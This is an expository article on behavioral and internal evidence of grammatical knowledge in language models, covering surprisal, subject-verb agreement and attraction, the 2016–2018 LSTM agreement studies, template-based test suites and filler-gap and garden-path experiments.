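# Behavioral tests and internal analysis as evidence of grammatical knowledge in language models

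## Language models, agreement and the two kinds of evidence

A language model is a computer system that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Its developers train it by having it predict the next word throughout a large body of text and adjusting it after each error, without writing in any rules of grammar. Since 2016 linguists and computer scientists have used two kinds of evidence to study how much grammar a system acquires in this way. Behavioral evidence consists of a model's outputs. Researchers present sentences and record which ones receive the higher probability. Internal evidence consists of the numbers a model computes to produce those outputs, which researchers can record, decode and alter. Much of this work concerns one rule of English, that a verb agrees with its subject in number, and its methods come from experiments that psychologists ran on human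 speakers decades earlier.

### Probabilities of words and sentences

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, a language model receives the words "Thanks for all the" and computes how likely "fish" is to follow. It computes such a number for every word in its vocabulary, and the numbers add up to one. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of these word-by-word probabilities:

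P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second factor is the probability of the second word given the first. The product is the sentence's string probability. Since nearly every factor is well below one, string probabilities are minute, and researchers usually work with logarithms. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

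surprisal(wᵢ) = −log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A word that was certain to appear has a surprisal of zero, and an unexpected word has a high surprisal. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The table uses invented probabilities to show the calculation for "The keys to the cabinet are" and its ungrammatical counterpart with "is".

| Word | Probability given the words before it (invented) | Surprisal in bits |
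|---|---|---|
| The | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| keys | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| to | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| the | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| cabinet | 0.002 | 9.0 |
| are | 0.08 | 3.6 |
| is (in place of "are") | 0.02 | 5.6 |

Multiplying the probabilities in the column gives 1.6 in a billion for the string with "are" and 0.4 in a billion for the string with "is". The surprisals add up to 29.2 and 31.2 bits. Because the first five words are the same in both strings, the first string is four times as probable as the second, which is also the ratio between the two verbs. If both strings continued with "on the table", the gap could widen or narrow, since the probabilities of the later words also depend on the verb. Some experiments therefore compare the two verbs, and others compare whole sentences.

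Most current models work with pieces of words, or tokens. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Researchers calculate a whole word's surprisal by adding up the surprisals of its tokens, as *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading* (2026) describes.

Surprisal came to this field from the study of human reading. In 2001 John Hale proposed that the difficulty of a word is proportional to its surprisal, and Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached an equivalent theory by treating difficulty as the work of revising expectations about a sentence. Researchers can't directly observe the probabilities in a person's head. According to *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026), they test the theory by using large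 language models as stand-ins for human expectations and making an assumption about how surprisal relates to something measurable, such as reading time.

Training is meant to reduce the model's error in predicting the next word. At each word of the training text, this error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. The text has no labels for singular and plural, or for which sentences are ungrammatical.

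### Agreement, and the errors people make

In English, singular subjects take singular verbs and plural subjects take plural verbs, as in "The key is on the table" and "The keys are on the table". Verbs other than "be" show the difference only in the third person of the present tense ("the boy runs", "the boys run"), so test sentences usually have a present-tense verb or a form of "be".

An English verb agrees in number with the main noun, or head, of its subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor because it stands between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number. Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*,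 state the rule in terms of hierarchy, with the verb agreeing with the highest noun phrase that precedes it in its clause. "Highest" refers to the way words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. "The cabinet" is part of "to the cabinet", which is part of "the keys to the cabinet", and only the largest of these is the subject.

Rules that use only the order of the nouns do worse. The next table compares the verb given by two such rules with the correct verb, using the cabinet sentence and one from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "The flights the airline was canceling were full".

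| Words so far | Correct verb | "Agree with the first noun" | "Agree with the most recent noun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | are | are | is |
| The flights the airline | was | were | was |
| The flights the airline was canceling | were | were | was |

Each of the two rules fails on some sentences. A rule that counts words fails too, because there is no upper limit on the distance between subject and verb. In an example from *Attraction Effects for Verbal Gender and Number Are Similar but Not Identical*, twenty-five words about a French team's victory separate "the fencers" from "are", and the verb is still plural. Linguists conclude from such facts that speakers organize a sentence as phrases within phrases, even though they utter it as a string. The use of "herself" and of "any" is also evidence for this, since it too depends on structure. Agreement has the practical advantage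 of a clear right answer. Its drawback is that in most everyday sentences the subject is close to the verb, so a simple rule of word order also gives the right answer. Only sentences with attractors, or with one clause inside another, can distinguish between the hypotheses.

People sometimes get such sentences wrong. Bock and Miller elicited these errors from 40 students at Michigan State University. Each student heard the beginnings of sentences, spoken fast, and had to repeat and complete each one quickly. In the critical items, a second noun followed the subject's head noun. The two nouns matched in number in some versions and differed in others, as in "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet". The students made 63 agreement errors and completed 737 sentences correctly. In most of the other responses, the verb did not show number or the student garbled the beginning. Of the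 63 errors, 57 came after beginnings whose nouns differed in number.

Of those 57 errors, 50 occurred with a singular subject and a plural attractor ("The key to the cabinets are") and 7 with a plural subject and a singular attractor. Bock and Miller took this as a sign that speakers had not simply mistaken the nearest noun for the subject, since singular attractors should then have caused as many errors as plural ones. The field's favorite example, "The keys to the cabinet", has a singular attractor, so it belongs to the type that people seldom get wrong.

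An old explanation of these errors, from the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen, was that speakers who are slow to reach the verb have forgotten the number of the subject. Bock and Miller tested this by lengthening half of the sentence beginnings, so that "the key to the cabinets" became "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". The longer versions were much harder to repeat, but after singular subjects with plural attractors the students made 25 errors with each length. Students' scores on a test of memory during speech also did not predict how often they got the verb right. Meaning had little influence either. In a second experiment with 64 people, living attractors such as "authors" caused no more errors than inanimate ones such as "speeches", once Bock and Miller had allowed for the kinds of verb that each called for.

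Attraction also affects comprehension. *Error-Driven Retrieval in Agreement Attraction Rarely Leads to Misinterpretation* reports that readers often accept "The key to the cabinets are rusty" as grammatical and do not slow down at the verb as they do at other agreement errors. Researchers have found attraction in speech in many languages, although *Number Attraction in Pronoun Production* mentions evidence that it is almost absent in Czech.

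Psychologists still have more than one account of how speakers and readers come to make agreement errors such as "the key to the cabinets are". *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* describes one account, in which the plural marking of "cabinets" spreads upward and affects the number of the whole subject phrase. On another account, the error arises in memory when the reader reaches the verb, searches for a noun with the right features, and retrieves a plural noun in the wrong position. Either process can produce the error, so an error count alone fits both accounts, and psychologists need further predictions on which the two differ to choose between them.

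### Knowing a language and using it

Linguists generally don't take such errors as evidence that the speaker lacks the rule. They rely on a distinction that Chomsky drew in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) between competence, which is a speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, which is the use of the language on actual occasions, where memory limits, distraction and mistakes also play a part. Performance directly reflects competence only in an idealized speaker unaffected by these factors, so linguists have to infer the rules from what real speakers say and accept. A student who says "the key to the cabinets are" in a hurried experiment, but would correct it on reading it over, knows the rule and has misapplied it.

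Chomsky also distinguished grammaticality from acceptability. A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of the language, which is a matter of competence. Its acceptability is how natural and easy to understand it is, which is a matter of performance. A sentence can have one property without the other. "I called the man who wrote the book that you told me about up" breaks no rule of English, but it is clumsy and most people would avoid it. A sentence that begins "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out" is also grammatical, but few listeners can follow it. The example of the key and the rusty cabinets shows the opposite, an ungrammatical sentence that readers let pass. Experimenters can collect only acceptability judgments from people, as ratings or choices, and infer grammaticality from them. Chomsky doubted that any practical test would pick out exactly the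 grammatical sentences.

String probability is a third property. A language model gives every string of words a probability above zero, even the ungrammatical ones, and a grammatical sentence about a common subject will be more probable than an equally grammatical one about a rare subject. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one detail that makes one of them ungrammatical, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and its counterpart with "is" in place of "are". These two have the same length, the same nouns and nearly the same meaning, so grammar is the main difference that could affect their probabilities. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact definition, in which the ungrammatical sentence must be a likely botched attempt at the same message and exactly one error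 away from the correct version.

### Inside the network

The models in these experiments are neural networks, which turn each word into a list of numbers and transform that list step by step into a prediction. Nearly all of them use one of two designs.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes a sentence one word at a time, combining each new word with what it has kept from earlier ones. Jurafsky and Martin introduce the design with the sentence about the flights. It is easy to predict "was" right after "airline", but to predict "were" a network has to keep the plural of "flights" available while it processes a singular noun and a singular verb. An LSTM has a separate store for such information, controlled by gates, which are sets of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers to let them through or suppress them. One gate erases part of the store, another adds new material,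 and a third determines how much of the store affects the current prediction. Training sets the weights that determine when each gate opens. The Italian model examined in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) is an LSTM with two layers of 650 units each.

The transformer has since become the standard design for large language models. Each position in the text can draw directly on all earlier positions, without a running store, through a mechanism called attention, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in another chapter of their textbook. The network computes a "query" for the current word and a "key" and a "value" for that word and each earlier one, all of them lists of numbers. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on the corresponding value, and the output is the weighted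 sum of the values. At "cabinet", where the network has to predict the verb, attention could in principle bring in information from the word "keys" in a single step, however many words lie between. Each attention head performs one such calculation. A transformer has many heads in parallel in each layer and from 12 to 96 or more stacked layers; GPT-3 has 9,216 heads in all.

In both designs, a hidden state is the list of numbers that the network computes at a given word and layer, and each number is the activity of one unit. Lakretz and colleagues' model thus has 1,300 such numbers at every word. The numbers are not labeled with what they represent. If the network encodes that the subject is plural, this may show in one unit, or only in a pattern across hundreds of units. Researchers can still measure every number in a hidden state. They can also set a unit to zero, or copy in its value from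 another sentence, and run the rest of the computation from there. Psychologists have no comparable access to the people whose agreement errors they study.

### What follows from a preference for "are"

Suppose a model gives "are" four times the probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". This result alone shows very little, because a model that favored "are" after every noun would produce it too. If the model also favors "is" after "The key to the cabinets", that rules out this explanation, along with the rule of agreeing with the most recent noun. The model could still be agreeing with the first noun, and ruling that out requires a sentence like the one about the flights. Behavioral evidence becomes stronger as it rules out other explanations, so its strength depends on which ones the experimenters have thought of. Millière raises a more general version of this worry, that a model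 writing fluent, grammatical paragraphs might have learned the structure of the language or might depend on shallow statistical patterns in an enormous amount of text.

A model's errors are as hard to interpret as its successes. When a person says "the key to the cabinets are", linguists treat this as a performance error because they have other evidence that the speaker knows the agreement rule. Whether a model's errors can be explained the same way depends on whether the model has learned such a rule.

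Internal evidence bears on both problems, and Millière distinguishes two ways of getting it. Probing studies try to decode a property, such as the number of the subject, from the model's hidden states. Interventional studies change the hidden states and measure the effect on the output. If altering a few units at "cabinet" switched the model's preference from "are" to "is", those units would be part of how it arrives at its verb, which comparing probabilities could not establish. Decoding is weaker evidence because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Linguists and philosophers also disagree on the prior question of whether knowing a rule of grammar requires a particular kind of internal process or only the right judgments on enough sentences.

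## Subject-verb agreement tests, 2016 to 2018

The first large test of agreement in LSTMs, in 2016, suggested that learning to predict the next word does not teach a network which noun a verb agrees with. By 2018, two teams had tested other LSTMs on the same sentences and reported the opposite. Even small recent models, with 125 million adjustable weights (parameters), average 95.8% correct on agreement pairs in European languages, according to *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026). But Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two recent models new nouns and found that accuracy still fell as they put more attractors between subject and verb.

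### The Wikipedia test

Linzen and colleagues tested whether an LSTM, which has no built-in representation of phrases, could learn a rule that depends on them. They searched Wikipedia for sentences of fewer than 50 words with a present-tense verb. For each sentence, the model had to predict from the words before the verb whether the verb was singular or plural. The verb in the text supplied the answer, so nobody had to identify the subject by hand. This gave them about 1.35 million problems, of which they used 9% for training and 1% for checking progress during training. They kept the remaining 1.21 million for the test because the constructions that interested them are rare.

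In the main experiment, the network's only task was this choice between singular and plural, and it received the right answer with every training problem (supervised training). The network was tiny, with 50 units and 50 numbers to represent each word. It was wrong on 0.83% of the test problems, averaged over 20 training runs.

An error rate below 1% is not enough to show that a network has mastered the rule, because about 95% of the verbs can be predicted from the nouns alone. Linzen and colleagues found this by training other networks on only the nouns of each sentence, in order. From "The keys to the cabinet", such a network receives "keys cabinet", with no indication of how the two nouns are related. Its error rate was still only 4.2%, or 4.5% in a version that also received pronouns and names.

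Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a network has learned to find the subject or just makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, because most test sentences are easy. In *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better*, Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues (2018) found no attractors in 94.7% of the test problems, one in 4.3%, and four in only 561 problems out of 1.21 million. By these counts, a network that always used the most recent noun would fail on every problem with an attractor and still score close to 95%.

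Linzen and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty. Errors hardly rose when up to 15 words separated the subject and verb, as long as none of them was a noun. An intervening noun of the same number as the subject also made little difference. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, meaning that it differed in number from the subject, the error rate rose to 6.5% after singular subjects and 5.4% after plural ones. On the same problems, the networks that received only nouns were wrong 40% to 46% of the time. With four attractors, the supervised network was wrong 17.6% of the time and the nouns-only networks up to 84%. So the supervised network relied a good deal on words that the nouns-only networks lacked, such as "to" and "that".

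Like Bock and Miller's students, the LSTM made more errors with plural attractors than with singular ones, but the difference was much smaller. Relative clauses between subject and verb caused more errors, as one might expect, because they usually contain a verb of their own that agrees with the attractor. In sentences with one attractor, the error rate was 3.2% without a relative clause, 9.9% with one that began with a word like "that", and 25% with one that had no such opening word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". Linzen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a fair amount of syntax but relied too heavily on small grammatical words. It also made errors on compounds such as "conservation refugees", for which it predicted a singular verb.

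They also looked briefly inside this network. They wrote 80 sentence beginnings, 40 like "The toys of the boy" and 40 like "The toys that the boy", with different nouns in singular and plural. The next verb agrees with "toys" in the first kind and with "boy" in the second, as in "The toys that the boy likes". The network was right on all 40 beginnings with "of" and wrong on three of the 40 with "that". The activity of one unit, Unit 1, tracked the number of the first noun through the phrase with "of", but it reset at "that" and then tracked the number of the second noun.

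The network wrongly predicted a plural verb after a longer beginning, "The houses that the man from the office across the street". Unit 1 had gradually lost the information that the sentence was still inside the relative clause, though Unit 0 retained it. Unit 46 held the number of the main subject throughout, while Unit 27 followed the most recent noun. Linzen and colleagues presented these as first observations. They recorded the units without altering them, so they could not tell which ones the prediction depended on. Unlike a language model, the network had also been given the correct answers during training.

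### The language models of 2016

Linzen and colleagues then varied what the LSTM received in training. The table lists the four training tasks and the errors on all test problems, easy and hard combined.

| Training task | What the network received | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number prediction | The words before the verb, and whether the verb was singular or plural | 0.83% |
| Verb inflection | The same, plus the verb itself in its singular form | 0.8% |
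| Grammaticality judgment | Whole sentences, half of them with the wrong verb form, each labeled grammatical or ungrammatical | 2.5% |
| Language modeling | Plain text, with the task of predicting each next word | 6.78% |

Only the network in the last row is a language model. Linzen and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to two forms of the verb that had occurred in the text, such as "write" and "writes", and counted it right if the correct form was more probable. It was right on 93% of the problems. The nouns-only networks did better, though they had received the answers in training. On the sentences with the most attractors, the language model did worse than chance. A network that had only lost track of the subject would be right about half the time, so the attractors must have been biasing it toward the wrong form.

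Linzen and colleagues foresaw the objection that their 50-unit language model might be too small, since distributing probability over 10,000 words is harder than choosing between two answers. They therefore repeated the test with a language model from Google, then among the best. It had two layers of 8,192 units and 1.04 billion parameters, and was trained on a billion words. Each sentence took about five seconds to compute, so they tested 500 for each number of attractors. With one attractor, Google's model had an error rate of 28.5%, against 32.6% for their own small model on the same sentences. With four attractors, Google's model did worse than a rule of always choosing the singular.

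Adding more units or more text didn't seem to help much. Linzen and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can learn agreement from explicit supervision, but that next-word prediction alone is not a sufficient signal. They recommended adding grammatical supervision wherever a system needs to get such dependencies right. They also thought the result made these networks less plausible as models of how children acquire language, since children rarely hear ungrammatical sentences labeled as such.

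### Nonsense sentences

Bernardy and Lappin (2017), in *Using Deep Neural Networks to Learn Syntactic Agreement*, repeated the work with about 24 million examples and a range of larger networks. They expected a supervised network to find the pattern more easily if they kept only the 100 most common words and replaced the rest with labels for part of speech and number, because this would remove information irrelevant to agreement. The networks did worse with the labels than with the words. Bernardy and Lappin took this to mean that networks learn agreement partly from detailed information about individual words, including their meanings.

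Bernardy and Lappin also trained a language model that did much better than both of those from 2016. This was not a clean refutation, because the model worked with the 100-word vocabulary and, as they acknowledge, the labels brought in an element of supervision. Its success also depended on how they scored it. When they compared the two forms of the verb in the sentence, as Linzen and colleagues had done, it clearly outperformed Google's model. When they instead compared the total probability of all verbs with the right number with that of all verbs with the wrong number, it did about as well as Linzen and colleagues' small model.

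A network that uses meaning may choose the correct verb form with little knowledge of grammar. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, illustrate the problem with "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark". A network could choose "bark" because dogs bark and neighborhoods don't, without any information about which noun is the subject. The experiment therefore used sentences that are grammatical but meaningless, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", to which the title alludes.

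Gulordava and colleagues took sentences in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian from treebanks, which are collections of text with the grammatical structure marked. They kept those in which at least three words separate the two words that agree. They made nine nonsense versions of each sentence by replacing every content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives and so on) with a random word of the same class and grammatical form, leaving words such as "the" and "for" in place. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The last word should still be "finds", not "find", because it has to match "stays", but the meanings of the other words don't help to predict it.

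The LSTMs were ordinary language models, each trained to predict the next word on about 80 million words of Wikipedia text in its language. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the correct form received the higher probability, averaged over the best five models for each language. For comparison, the last column gives the results of a model that predicts each word from how often sequences of up to five words occur in the same text.

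| Language | Original sentences | LSTM, originals | LSTM, nonsense | Five-word counts, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 119 | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 41 | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 373 | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 442 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

Word-sequence counts did about as badly on the nonsense sentences as always choosing the more frequent of the two forms, so familiar word sequences aren't enough to find the answer. Gulordava and colleagues also trained an LSTM that could use only five words at a time. It scored 58.2% on the English nonsense sentences, compared with 74.1% for the LSTM without this limit, so the unlimited LSTM must have been using words from further back.

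The English results are the weakest part of this evidence. They come from only 41 original sentences in two constructions, and the modest overall drop in accuracy, from 81.0% to 74.1%, combines two large changes in opposite directions. When replacement words made the sentences meaningless, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7% for subjects and verbs with a clause between them, but rose from 67.5% to 82.5% for pairs of verbs joined by a conjunction, like "stays" and "finds". Gulordava and colleagues explain the rise by ambiguous originals such as "if you have any questions or need", where "needs" would also be possible, as a noun. Their replacement words seldom allowed such double readings. The English models therefore seem to have depended a good deal on meaning for subject-verb agreement itself. The Italian models seem to have hardly depended on it, since their accuracy in the corresponding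 construction only fell from 93.3% to 92.5%.

Gulordava and colleagues also gave the complete Italian test to native speakers recruited online. Each speaker saw a sentence up to the critical word and chose between its singular and plural forms. The speakers were right on 94.5% of the original sentences and 88.4% of the nonsense ones, two to three points above the LSTM on both. Removing the meaning lowered their accuracy by six points, about as much as it lowered the LSTM's. Since Italian speakers know how agreement works, a drop of this size is not evidence that a network lacks the rule. The same sentences also tended to be difficult for both people and models. In a nonsense phrase that translates as "truly pedestrian orchard of rules", both favored the form of "pedestrian" that agrees with "rules", which is a reasonable reading.

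This team, which again included Linzen, tested its English model on the 2016 Wikipedia sentences, leaving out any that had been in the model's training text. The model performed far better than Google's and nearly as well as the network trained with the correct answers. The team left open which differences between the models explained the improvement over Google's. It tentatively concluded that LSTMs can construct abstract grammatical representations from text alone. Researchers soon began to look for these representations inside the model, as in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019).

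The evidence that networks had learned rules of grammar was still indirect, because nobody had observed such a rule inside one. To test whether networks simply followed the last noun before the verb, Linzen and colleagues had looked at sentences where doing so gives the wrong verb. Gulordava and colleagues tested whether networks relied on meaning or memorized sequences by building nonsense sentences in which neither helps. If a model still preferred the correct verb, they credited it with some knowledge of syntax. Millière accepts this inference and takes the results on nonsense sentences as support for the view that the networks were learning useful syntax and not just memorizing which words occur together.

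### More units on the same test

Kuncoro and colleagues returned to the 2016 test to check whether the size of the network had caused the earlier errors. They trained LSTMs with different numbers of units as plain language models on about 142,000 sentences from the same Wikipedia data. The error rates for their 350-unit network appear in a post by Jia (2019) for a Stanford reading group, which has the same title as the paper. On sentences without attractors, the network's error rate was 1.3%. The next table compares its results on harder sentences with those of the 2016 models. The figures for four attractors in the first two rows come from Jia and from Bernardy and Lappin.

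| Network | Training task | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | Next word | 32.6% | about 70% |
| Google, two layers of 8,192 units | Next word | 28.5% | about 45% |
| Linzen and colleagues, 50 units | Singular or plural | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| Kuncoro and colleagues, 350 units | Next word | 3.0% | 13.8% |

The language model in the last row was trained without singular or plural labels, yet it made fewer errors than the supervised network of 2016. It also had seven times as many units, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training task. The result shows that next-word prediction can produce the right preferences on this test, but the model may have matched the verb to the first noun without identifying the subject, since the two are the same in most of the sentences with several attractors.

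According to the abstract, LSTMs learn these dependencies "provided they have enough capacity", meaning enough units. Capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Google's model had more than twenty times as many units in each layer and did far worse. In their conference slides, Kuncoro and colleagues name the kind of text and the training settings as further causes. In their tests, a language model trained on the billion-word corpus, which is mostly news, had a 20% error rate with four attractors. An LSTM that processed text letter by letter had a 27.8% error rate, perhaps because the subject and verb are much further apart when counted in letters.

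These differences would barely have shown up in perplexity, the usual measure of a language model. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal per word in bits, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 50 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. Kuncoro and colleagues' networks of 50 and 150 units differed in perplexity by only about 10%, but the larger network did much better on sentences with attractors. Such sentences are so rare that a network that handles them badly can still predict ordinary text almost as well as one that handles them well.

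Gulordava and colleagues found that those of their LSTMs with lower perplexity tended to be better at agreement, with correlations from −0.55 in Hebrew to −0.78 in English. This relation did not hold when Kuncoro and colleagues compared an LSTM with a different design, a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds up the phrase structure of a sentence as it goes and combines the words of each finished phrase into a single list of numbers. With four attractors, this network made 7.1% errors, about half as many as the LSTM, yet its perplexity was worse (77.9 against 72.6). Giving an ordinary LSTM the same phrase structure as extra symbols in its training text brought no improvement, so the advantage came from combining words into phrases as part of the network's design.

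### From failure to inability

Linzen and colleagues correctly reported that their small language model and Google's large one failed on sentences with attractors, but later work overturned the generalization from these two models to next-word prediction as a whole. The claim that this kind of training is insufficient covers every LSTM that could be trained this way, so a single LSTM that learns the pattern refutes it. Failures are much weaker evidence, because a network can fail for reasons unrelated to the training task, such as too few units, the wrong settings, or training text that differs too much from the test. Bernardy and Lappin's two ways of scoring also show that the same model can look competent or poor depending on which probabilities researchers compare.

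Testing Google's model was a reasonable way to address the first of these possibilities. But that model differed from the small one in its text and training settings as well as its size, so its failure could not rule out that a larger network would have succeeded under other conditions. Kuncoro and colleagues changed the size while keeping the Wikipedia data, and found that size mattered. If they and Gulordava's team had also failed, the negative conclusion would have been more credible, though it would still have depended on how many sizes and settings researchers had tried.

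In 2016, LSTMs seemed to need supervision to learn agreement, which counted against them as models of how children acquire language. Gulordava and colleagues argued in 2018 that text itself contains enough information to trigger some form of syntactic learning, even in a system with no built-in preference for syntactic structure. That removes the 2016 objection, but the scores of a network trained on Wikipedia are little evidence of whether children learn agreement in a similar way.

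## Test suites covering many constructions and languages

The agreement tests of 2016 to 2018 mostly used sentences from existing text, where difficult cases are rare. In *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, Marvin and Linzen (2018) instead generated sentences from templates, which let them test several rules of grammar with as many examples as they needed. Other researchers soon wrote test suites for dozens of English constructions, and by 2025 a suite covered agreement in 101 languages. Large models of that year chose the right form in about 99% of the English sentence pairs, but in only about 80% of the pairs from languages with little text online.

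### Sentences from templates

A template is a series of slots, each with a list of words, such as the nouns "author" and "pilot" for one slot and the verbs "laughs" and "smiles" for another. A program generates every combination and pairs each sentence, such as "The author laughs", with an ungrammatical version, such as "The author laugh". Marvin and Linzen produced about 350,000 pairs this way and tested two rules besides agreement. A reflexive pronoun such as "himself" must match a noun in its own clause, so "The bankers thought the pilot embarrassed himself" is grammatical, but the version with "themselves" is not. A negative polarity item such as "ever" needs, roughly speaking, a negative phrase above it in the structure of the sentence. "No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous" meets this condition, but "The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous"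 does not, because "no" is inside the relative clause "that no security guards like".

These two sentences about authors differ from the first word on, so there is no single position where a right and a wrong form can be compared. Marvin and Linzen therefore compared the probabilities of complete sentences. They also asked 100 people online to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair, and excluded 16 of them for errors on the simplest pairs. Their LSTM had the same size and training text as Gulordava and colleagues' English model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50%.

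| Construction | Grammatical example | LSTM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The author laughs | 94 | 96 |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents smiles | 57 | 85 |
| Agreement across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 50 | 85 |
| Agreement inside a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love swims | 84 | 78 |
| Simple reflexive | The senators embarrassed themselves | 83 | 96 |
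| Reflexive across a relative clause | The manager that the architects like doubted himself | 55 | 87 |
| Simple negative polarity item | No students have ever lived here | 40 | 98 |

When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the LSTM mostly favored the verb that agreed with the nearer noun. Its overall accuracy of 57%, which is close to chance, hides this pattern, but the templates include every combination of singular and plural nouns, so each can be scored separately. The LSTM was right on at least 98% of the pairs when both nouns were plural and on about 85% when both were singular. It was right on only 8% to 12% when a plural attractor followed a singular subject, as in "The author next to the security guards smiles". A collection of natural sentences rarely contains enough examples of each combination to reveal this.

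The result for "ever" shows how a template can go wrong. The template paired the grammatical "No students have ever lived here" with the ungrammatical "Most students have ever lived here", and "most students" is probably a more common phrase than "no students". A model based on five-word counts (a 5-gram model) chose the right sentence only 6% of the time. The LSTM seemed to distinguish the two sentences once it reached "ever", but not by enough to outweigh the difference at the beginning. Marvin and Linzen acknowledged that this contrast was less successful than the others.

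### Four sentences for one dependency

One way to remove such differences is to use four sentences instead of two. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) does this for sentences like "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise". The filler, "what", stands for the thing devoured, and the gap is the empty position after the verb where an object would normally be. Each requires the other. The four sentences cover every combination of filler and gap being present or absent, and B and C are ungrammatical. The surprisals in the table are invented and cover all the words after "devoured".

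| | Sentence | Filler | Gap | Surprisal in bits (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | no | no | 30 |
| B | I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise | yes | no | 34 |
| C | I know that the lion devoured at sunrise | no | yes | 22 |
| D | I know what the lion devoured at sunrise | yes | yes | 15 |

Wilcox and colleagues calculate the interaction of the two factors:

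(S(B) − S(A)) − (S(D) − S(C)) = (34 − 30) − (15 − 22) = 4 + 7 = 11 bits

Within each pair of brackets, the words after "devoured" are the same, so the rarity of "gazelle" cancels out. A general effect of "what" cancels out too. If "what" made all later words 4 bits more surprising, with or without a gap, D would have a surprisal of 26 bits and the interaction would be 4 − 4 = 0. A positive interaction therefore means the model's predictions link the filler to the gap. It does not show whether the model has learned both halves of the link, since differences of 0 and 11 bits give the same total as differences of 4 and 7. For this reason, *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two differences separately.

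Wilcox and colleagues applied the design to Google's LSTM and Gulordava and colleagues' English LSTM. Both had clearly positive interactions for gaps in subject, object and prepositional-object positions. Inserting up to 12 words between filler and gap made little difference. The interaction in a 5-gram model was exactly zero. So Google's model, which had done badly on agreement with attractors, had learned a different long-distance dependency quite well.

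English also has places where a gap cannot occur, which linguists call islands. A clause with "whether" is one, so "I know what Alex said whether your friend devoured at the party" is ungrammatical. If a model has learned this, the interaction should shrink when the gap is inside the island. It shrank for some islands, including clauses with "after" or "while", but neither LSTM treated a phrase within the subject as an island, as in the ungrammatical "I know who the painting by fetched a high price at auction". A smaller interaction could also mean that the network loses all earlier information when it enters an island. *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) reports evidence against this, since the models it tested carried expectations about gender into islands.

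### Models in the place of human readers

Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, extended the approach to sentences that are grammatical but hard to read, using surprisal as the counterpart of human reading time. In "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped on the carpet", readers first take "brought" as the main verb and have to revise this when they reach "tripped", which psychologists call a garden path effect. Inserting "who was" before "brought" prevents the misreading, so the resulting drop in surprisal at "tripped" measures how far the model's predictions had relied on that misreading.

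The drop was 3.6 bits in Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM and 1.9 bits in Google's. It was 2.8 bits in a recurrent neural network grammar trained on only a million words with their phrase structure marked, and 0.3 bits in an LSTM trained on the same words without the marking. Replacing "brought" with "given" should eliminate the effect, because "given" cannot be the main verb. In the first three models the effect became smaller but did not disappear.

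The models also differed from people. The longer a misreading lasts, the harder it is for readers to recover from it. When Futrell and colleagues lengthened the ambiguous part of a similar type of sentence, the effect shrank in two of the four models and did not change reliably in the other two.

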